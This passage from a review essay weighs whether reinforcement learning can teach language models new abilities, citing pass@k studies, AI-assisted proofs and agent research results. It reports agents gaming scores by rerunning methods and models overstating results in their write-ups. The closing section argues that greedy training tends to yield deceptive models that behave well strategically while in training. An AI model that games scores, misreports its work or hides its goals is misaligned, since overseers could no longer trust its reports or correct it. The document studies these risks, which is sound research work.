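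*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a formula for the comparison. Let D(p) be the share of problems with a success chance of at most p after training, minus the share before. Then

change in pass@k = −k × ∫ (1 − p)^(k−1) D(p) dp

where p runs from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is tiny unless p is small compared with 1, and the more attempts there are, the smaller p has to be. At 1,000 attempts, the comparison depends mainly on problems that a model solves less than about once in a few hundred attempts. The paper also proves that, under two assumptions, any RLVR update that improves single-attempt accuracy will fall behind the base model at some large enough k.

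This theorem doesn't settle the matter, because a "large enough" number of attempts can be impractically large. Suppose a base model has a one in ten billion chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on 999 of every 1,000 problems and lowers it to zero on the other. The base model would need about 70 billion attempts per problem to overtake the trained one, so anyone who used both models would say that the trained one had gained an ability.

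### Problems gained and problems lost

Average pass@k can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during training. Some became solvable, but average pass@256 didn't reveal this because the model stopped solving an even larger number of other problems. In a separate test, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% chance of success fails eight times in a row 92% of the time. Even so, the result suggests that the choice of training problems affects how much ability a model loses. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lead to larger declines.

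*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports that the losses come from a small group of problems. Training made the average problem easier at almost every level of difficulty, but for 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Of two problems that were equally hard for the base model, one could become several times easier while the trained model got stuck on the other. In runs of up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, the model trained with GRPO fell behind the base model from about 200 attempts onwards, while a model trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

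*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps when a model's most common answer is right, and can do harm when a right answer is present but less common. The paper tests a method that protects problems of the second kind, and most of the method's advantage comes from keeping the model able to solve them. This evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks. Losing the ability to solve such problems matters to anyone who combines a model with a search, because repeated attempts and a reliable checker are useful for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

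These results support only a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. Standard training does make some rare solutions rarer, and greedily reinforcing whatever already works is a plausible cause. But it also enables the model to solve some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, so those failures don't show that a problem is beyond what training can teach.

### Problems the base model never solved

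ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was an early challenge to the sceptical view. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that long training brought gains even on some tasks where the base model had failed no matter how many times they sampled it. The clearest cases were puzzles about letters drawn on a grid. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile this with the findings of Yue and colleagues by dividing training into two stages. Early training mostly reinforces solutions that are already common, which can narrow a model's range, while longer training can make rarer solutions more common.

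Liu and colleagues trained on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned and from where. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore built tasks that a model was very unlikely to have seen. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They then invented a programming language for the factories and a new set of puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

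Sun and colleagues started with a base model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, that solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. They then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. The score improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model still wrote hardly any fully correct programs. When they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

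Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. A success rate of one in a thousand would produce at least one correct program in about half the steps, while a rate of one in a million would produce one about every 1,300 steps. The partial credit only had to make correct programs common enough for the model to learn to solve the puzzles from the ordinary reward.

Someone could still argue that the base model had the ability all along. It failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles, but a model with an average success chance of one in 4,000 would do that about 4% of the time. This objection doesn't help the doubters much. If a chance too small to show up in 12,800 attempts counts as an existing ability, then staying close to the base model is a very weak limit. Otherwise, training found something new through small, local changes.

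Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stopped rising, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if it taught something the harder task needed. Practice at matching patterns in the tape led to near-complete success on the original family, while equally difficult practice at treating the colours as binary numbers did not. People may not know in advance which easier puzzles will help.

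A few worked examples can also get training started. Cai, Fang and colleagues tested five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find those just within its reach and those just beyond it. They picked ten of each, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used GRPO on a wider range of problems. After three rounds of this, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions supplied some of the new reasoning, so reinforcement learning did not discover all of it unaided. But the teacher's solutions covered only 20 problems per round, and they seem to have made many other problems easier to learn from.

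A language model can propose the intermediate steps. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model breaks a long task into short skills and specifies when each one applies, what it should achieve and how to reward it. Reinforcement learning trains a separate agent on each skill, and the language model uses the results to correct its specifications. This replaces one distant reward with a series of closer ones, much as in the ten-step example. The method depends on the language model dividing up the task roughly correctly, which is more likely for familiar tasks than for ones that nobody has solved.

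### Can models learn to combine skills?

New abilities are often combinations of old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, g turns "ab" into "aabb" and f(g("ab")) is "bbaa". They first taught the model the individual functions by next-token prediction, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

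In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a model that practised only single functions became very good at them but didn't learn to combine them. After practising simple combinations, it could handle more complex ones. This skill carried over to a completely different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Yuan and colleagues argue that sceptics reached the wrong conclusion because they tested models on problems that the base model could already solve fairly often, where there was little new to learn.

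*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar benefit with mathematics problems. Researchers joined problems in pairs so that the answer to the first became part of the second. They trained some models on the joined problems and others on the original ones, then tested both groups on chains of three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy on chains of three after training on single problems | After training on chains of two |
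|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the improvement may come from extra feedback about intermediate steps. A model can rarely get the final answer right without solving the first problem, so rewarding the final answer usually rewards the first step too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined problems also improves the individual skills, but training on those skills alone may not be enough for a model to solve combined problems.

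Reinforcement learning may be unable to start this process by itself. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the problems chain together small calculations, some of which require working backwards from a result. After a model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, although it could do each part separately. The paper notes a tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that models sometimes solved simple combinations of string functions by chance, which gave training something to reinforce, but almost never solved chains of three to five parts that way.

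To test whether a model has gone beyond its base model, researchers need to know what the base model learned. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented at a 2026 conference, therefore trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so that everything in its training data was known. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the model only for correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. A simpler method, in which the model imitated its own correct attempts, improved quickly at first but then levelled off. The paper attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its reorganising simple skills into larger strategies. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, from the same conference, similarly attributes the benefit of reinforcement learning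 on unfamiliar problems to the reuse of familiar steps in new combinations.

These combinations are not equally easy to learn. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) divides the work into two equal parts, while 2 × (3 + (4 × 5)) puts one calculation inside another. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned the balanced kind first, and remained unreliable when the nested part came last, as in the second example. But they learned to use more numbers than they had trained on, and to build expressions with shapes they had never seen. Pass@k would not have shown these differences, because it records only whether an answer was right.

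Results also differ between mathematics and programming. In the mathematics tests of *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on single features, such as gravity or a moving box, and it then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none before training. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea.

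Neither study found much ability to invent a new kind of solution. In the bouncing-ball experiment, some test problems had starting conditions that made the ball repeat the same path forever, and the trained model still solved almost none of them. This is the result closest to what doubters would predict for scientific discovery. But the model was small, had trained for only 300 steps, and had never been rewarded for finding such patterns.

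## What have complete AI systems achieved, and what searches did they use?

The model that failed to find looping paths for the bouncing ball had 4 billion parameters. In 2026, much larger systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These systems combined trained networks with a lot of search while running, programs that checked the results, and ideas from people, so gradient descent was only partly responsible for the proofs.

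### Ngo's list of tasks

Ngo listed nine tasks in a 2022 comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Wentworth had argued that most workable plans for curing cancer involve agents that acquire power. Ngo replaced curing cancer with other goals, starting with chess, where the argument clearly fails, and asked at which task it would start to hold. The list also gives a rough measure of progress.

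| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Done (Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997) |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Disputed |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Done in November 2026, by a mathematician working with Claude |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Not done by an AI system alone |
| Cure cancer | Not done |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Not done |
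| Take over the USA | Not done |
| Solve the alignment problem | Not done |
| Take over the galaxy | Not done |

The poem is hard to judge because there is no agreed test. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers couldn't tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, including Shakespeare, and on average preferred ChatGPT's. This is evidence about ordinary readers' tastes, which a critic could reasonably say have little to do with whether a poem reaches Shakespeare's level.

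Ngo guessed that Wentworth's argument failed for the first three tasks, the same three that AI systems have done or arguably done. One commenter had suggested that what matters is how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is very hard but isolated. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time, and a program can check a finished one. A company's founder, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether the plan was good.

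How a system does a task matters too. Another commenter pointed out that an algorithm that was very good only at trading stocks might build a billion-dollar company. Requiring a real product in a competitive industry would rule that out and test something much closer to the planning people associate with a pivotal act.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen.

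People devised much of the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba. Their method combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a flow that has a singularity. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the combined layers needed an irregular outside force, and the prize problem allows only a smooth one, so the remaining task was to find layers that worked with a smooth force.

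OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of agents that all used the same unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI's staff began the work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They also set easier problems, including the Euler equations with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

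The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared them with the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century for one agent. The Navier–Stokes effort produced around 130 billion tokens, and Quanta's reporter heard an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. The search was huge, but it was very different from blind sampling because the agents forecast which approaches were promising. A partial proof earns no automatic score, so people and models had to judge which partial results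 seemed worth building on.

The proof checker seems to have contributed little to the discovery, because the agents had already found the argument before it was checked. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent another 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and this check confirmed the result.

The contribution of the trained weights is harder to separate from that of the search, because OpenAI's staff switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run, and OpenAI doesn't report how a weaker model or fewer agents would have done. The weights must have mattered a lot, since no feasible number of agents choosing symbols at random would have written the proof. Gradient descent had trained the model to read the relevant mathematics, propose approaches and notice mistakes.

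There is also a dispute about whose ideas the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problems using AI models, including OpenAI's. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, but that its solution to the Euler problem was completely different. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

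Some experts thought the proof relied on a loophole, because the problem they cared about has no outside force. Scientific American noted in September that the method might not extend to that case. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup without an outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes their result as stronger than OpenAI's.

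### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from a family that mathematicians understand well. If he was right, this gives the best possible bounds on the number of primes below a given size.

Anthropic had already set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis in the summer of 2026. Claude didn't settle it, but proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the line. The previous record was 41.6%. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of itself, and its human supervisors gave it little except encouragement.

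The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the hypothesis itself. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not be enough, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though infinitely many are squares. A search that aimed only to raise the percentage could therefore have reached 100% without solving the problem, much like the robots that ended up in a dead end close to the goal.

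The November proof took a different route. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from the primary account, a short note by Alpöge. Its timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof on 16 November of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

The OpenAI result and the proof both draw on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogous hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points by constructing a function that has a repeated zero at each one. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a zero of multiplicity five at every point, there can be at most 100 ÷ 5 = 20 points. Higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, which whole numbers do not have.

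Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting. They looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift was the analogue of one extra multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of such moments and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

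They released 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. The volunteers confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library is correct, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory.

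Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that, in a separate check, one checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the main theorems need. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The first proof was therefore more than 200 times longer than necessary.

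A checker matters more for a proof like this than for a short one. An unchecked argument of 17 million lines with one mistake per million lines would contain about 17 mistakes, any of which could invalidate it. With Lean, a model can build on thousands of earlier results without errors accumulating. A model can also use Lean to check a lemma before the whole proof exists, but not to find out whether the lemma will be useful.

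Human expertise probably contributed more to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge worked on with Claude, than to OpenAI's results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a comparison between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have done it alone.

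Marcus may be right, but nobody has tested this by giving Claude the same problem without Alpöge. Alpöge supplied a direction, but a network trained by gradient descent supplied steps that an expert found astonishing, which is still evidence against the claim that gradient descent cannot produce inventive reasoning. Alpöge's help is a fair reason to doubt that Claude could have chosen the direction itself, as a system working on a pivotal act would have to.

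It is too early to say how new the mathematics is. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that people value the hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The chain of lifts looks like such a connection, but Rubinstein and others are still working out a version that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements but does not prove any of them outright.

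In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI systems could prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies an evolutionary search to problems with a definite test. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. The system then repeats four steps:

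1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes an edit.
3. It runs the edited program and scores it.
4. It adds good programs to the database, where they can become parents.

A strictly greedy search would keep only the best program. AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ from it and maintains several partly separate populations, for much the same reason that novelty search helped in the mazes. A language model trained on a great deal of code proposes the mutations, so they are better informed than random edits, and a single mutation can rewrite a whole function.

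One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two four-by-four matrices using 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the numbers are complex. Each program it evolved was a version of gradient descent that searched for multiplication methods. The program's score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved that number, so a new program could outscore an earlier one by reaching the same number more often.

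The system involved three searches. Gradient descent had trained the language model, the evolutionary loop improved a program, and that program used gradient descent to look for the answer. Novikov and colleagues tested the system with parts removed and found that both the accumulated steps and the quality of the proposals mattered. The system did considerably worse when the language model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and it also did worse with only a small language model.

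Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. AlphaEvolve only works on tasks like these, where people can write a program to score each attempt.

### AI systems that research alignment

Part of alignment research can be scored this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report a 2026 project at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The project covered ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

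Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, chose a method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It shared this score with the others and started again. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the gap to perfection the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

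A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed across the benchmarks, so a method that closed 90%, 30% and 0% of the three gaps scored zero, while one that closed 40% of each scored 40%. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

Scores rose on all ten failures, and the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in long conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

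The models' other abilities declined somewhat. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed the check meant to reject harmful ones, because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published work on these failures spent up to eight hours each on their own ideas. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

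This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents scored about 150 methods for each failure. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The gains on unseen benchmarks are better evidence, since the agents couldn't optimise for those.

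The agents mostly refined known ideas. Of their methods against flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, as in an earlier paper. The variety of their ideas stayed flat or shrank slightly while scores rose. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues made agents discard any idea that an AI judge rated too low for novelty. The judge then rated the winning methods more novel than the human ideas. In the long conversations, the novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against flattery.

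A monitor found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues also let a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in the test conversations to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had undergone Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

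These results are some way from solving the alignment problem on Ngo's list, because the agents could work only on failures for which people had already written benchmarks. If nobody has noticed a failure, the agents have no score to improve.

### Can they invent a method?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Its report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

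These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Anthropic's agents had to improve on untrained models and people's first drafts, and could make a lot of progress by adjusting published methods, whereas Epoch's models had to match an invention already known to work well. Both groups of agents received scores for their experiments, so the difference seems to come from how far the target was from known ideas.

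Other tests had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a machine-learning research task without internet access. It found large differences between models, but none produced a fundamentally new method. CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, gave agents unpublished research questions and asked the scientists who had worked on them to judge the results (described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). The agents could do the engineering, but the scientists rejected both of the agents' papers.

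In November Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

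They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This may be their most serious fault for a system that searches, because generating more candidates doesn't help if the system then chooses the wrong one. In mathematics, a proof checker corrects such misjudgements. Most research has no equivalent, so Habryka's worry about judging plans fully applies there.

### Chollet and the ARC tests

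François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, has long argued that gradient descent only fits a curve to its training data. On this view, a fitted network can recombine patterns near those it has seen, but a truly new task needs a new program. Chollet therefore expected that developers would have to add a search over programs, guided by networks.

In the first two ARC tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In the third, the solver must work out the rules and goal of small games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of these games. The early scores below come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). The later ones come from two November 2026 posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head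 Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

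The difference between the setups matters because engineers might have added the missing search to one of them. MINT Research describes a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which affected only what the model retained and added no program search. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When the setup kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

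These scores are evidence against the strong form of Chollet's view, that a fitted network needs a separate, hand-built search. The weaker claim that it needs some form of search has held up better. Models that answered at once did very badly on the first ARC test, and scores rose sharply once models could reason at length before answering. When a preview version of o3 made the first big jump in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was in effect searching through chains of thought, which he treated as programs written in ordinary language. If so, search was necessary, but the network had learned to do it through reinforcement learning, much as the Sokoban agents learned to plan.

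### Byrnes on accumulating knowledge

Steven Byrnes doubts how well language models can build on their own ideas over months and years. In 2025 he named three ingredients of human progress: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them without any fixed limit. A scientist who works out a new concept can still think with it ten years later. Language models can generate and select ideas, but what a model works out while running doesn't change its weights. The model loses the result when the session ends unless somebody stores it or trains the model on it.

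Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July that uses a complex board game to measure whether AI systems improve at a hard task by attempting it. The results suggest that they struggle to improve this way.

The 2026 successes weaken the claim but don't refute it, because the systems accumulated knowledge outside their weights. OpenAI's agents built on the Euler solution and on insights from other groups. Alpöge and Claude began with a result that another company's AI system had found, and stored what they proved in Lean. Anthropic's alignment agents started each attempt in a fresh session, connected to earlier ones only by a file of notes and a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in the flattery experiment, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though the researchers ran each version only once.

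A store of notes is not obviously worse than a memory, as human science also depends on libraries. But a scientist learns to see problems differently, and it is uncertain how much of that a model can get from rereading its notes. People also decided what to keep at several points in the longest of these efforts, which lasted months. Byrnes's claim now looks too strong for mathematics and programming, where a checker can filter what goes into the store, but it is still a serious claim for subjects without a checker, where mistakes would accumulate along with the knowledge.

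### A model that stops at 1911

Critics can say of any AI discovery that the important ideas were already in the training data. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that would remove much of this doubt. According to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, the test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

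Deriving general relativity from the physics known in 1911 would directly test whether a trained network can revise its own concepts, since the theory replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. The theory could also be approached in steps. Physicists in 1911 had special relativity, Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 seconds of arc per century. An unsuccessful theory that Einstein worked on in 1913 gave a drift of only 18 seconds, so a model could have learned from the size of such an error, as Einstein did.

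The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data. The training data could also include later physics, through misdated books or modern introductions to old ones. The people running the test would know the answer and could easily give hints, and choosing Einstein's problem out of all the open problems of 1911 would already be quite a large hint.

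## What would greedy training mean for alignment?

Even if greedy training can produce a system able to derive general relativity, the order in which it builds the system's parts could still shape the system's goals. Humans are the usual precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more copies of their genes, yet people use contraception, and almost nobody sets out to have as many descendants as possible. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky said this is what happens "when you hill-climb and take wins in the order" in which a simple search finds them. Shah agreed that AI training could go wrong this way, but he did not agree that it almost certainly would.

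The mismatch didn't stop humans from becoming capable. Yudkowsky pointed out that abilities that evolved on the savannah also work in space. He expected AI systems' planning ability to carry over to new situations in the same way, but he expected their corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, to fail there. Shah saw no strong reason to expect this or to rule it out.

### Early rules that become goals

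Ruthenis (2022), in *Greed Is the Root of This Evil*, describes how greed could cause a similar mismatch in neural networks. The shortest route to a good network would first develop its model of the world until it represented whatever training rewards, and only then attach behaviour to that concept. Gradient descent takes the steepest route instead:

1. A network can only base its rules of behaviour on things it already represents. Early in training these are simple, such as bright light. Concepts such as a social group's future mood come much later.
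2. What training rewards usually depends on one of the later concepts.
3. Greedy training attaches rules to simpler things that tend to accompany the target, because these proxies raise the score immediately.
4. By the time the network represents the target itself, the proxies work so well that switching to the target would bring little improvement.
5. When the network acquires a general ability to plan, training uses this ability to carry out the existing rules more effectively, and the proxies become the system's goals.

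Ruthenis calls the loss of feedback about the target "gradient starvation". A simple classifier shows how strong the effect can be. Each example pushes the classifier towards using the target with a strength of 1 minus the probability it gives to the right answer. This probability starts at 50%, so the push starts at 0.5. If the classifier then learns a proxy that is right 99% of the time, and gives the proxy's answer a probability of 99%, then out of 100 examples, the 99 where the proxy works each push with a strength of 0.01, and the one where it fails pushes with a strength of 0.99. The average push is now about 0.02, a twenty-fifth of its initial strength.

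Half of the remaining push toward the target comes from the single example in which the proxy fails. Developers who know what the proxy is can therefore strengthen this push by adding more such examples. If the training data contains none, the proxy scores as well as the target, so the score doesn't favour the target, whether or not the search is greedy.

Once the system can plan, Ruthenis expects small improvements in planning to raise the score more than small corrections to the goals, which are spread over many parameters. Training corrects the goals only when better planning makes the proxies diverge from the target. Eventually the system understands that it is in training and starts to behave well for strategic reasons, which removes most of the pressure to correct its goals. Ruthenis expects this to happen soon after the proxies start to diverge from the target, and regards deceptive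 behaviour as the default result.

The early steps of this argument fit a network that learns about the world and how to act at the same time. But language models are first trained to predict text, which directly rewards knowledge of the world, whereas Ruthenis assumes that improving the world model brings no immediate gain. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model may already represent the intended goal. The argument also treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing, whereas the Sokoban agents' planning seems to consist of parts that are useful separately. However, the argument doesn't need a sudden jump to general intelligence, as long as the proxies come before the planner.

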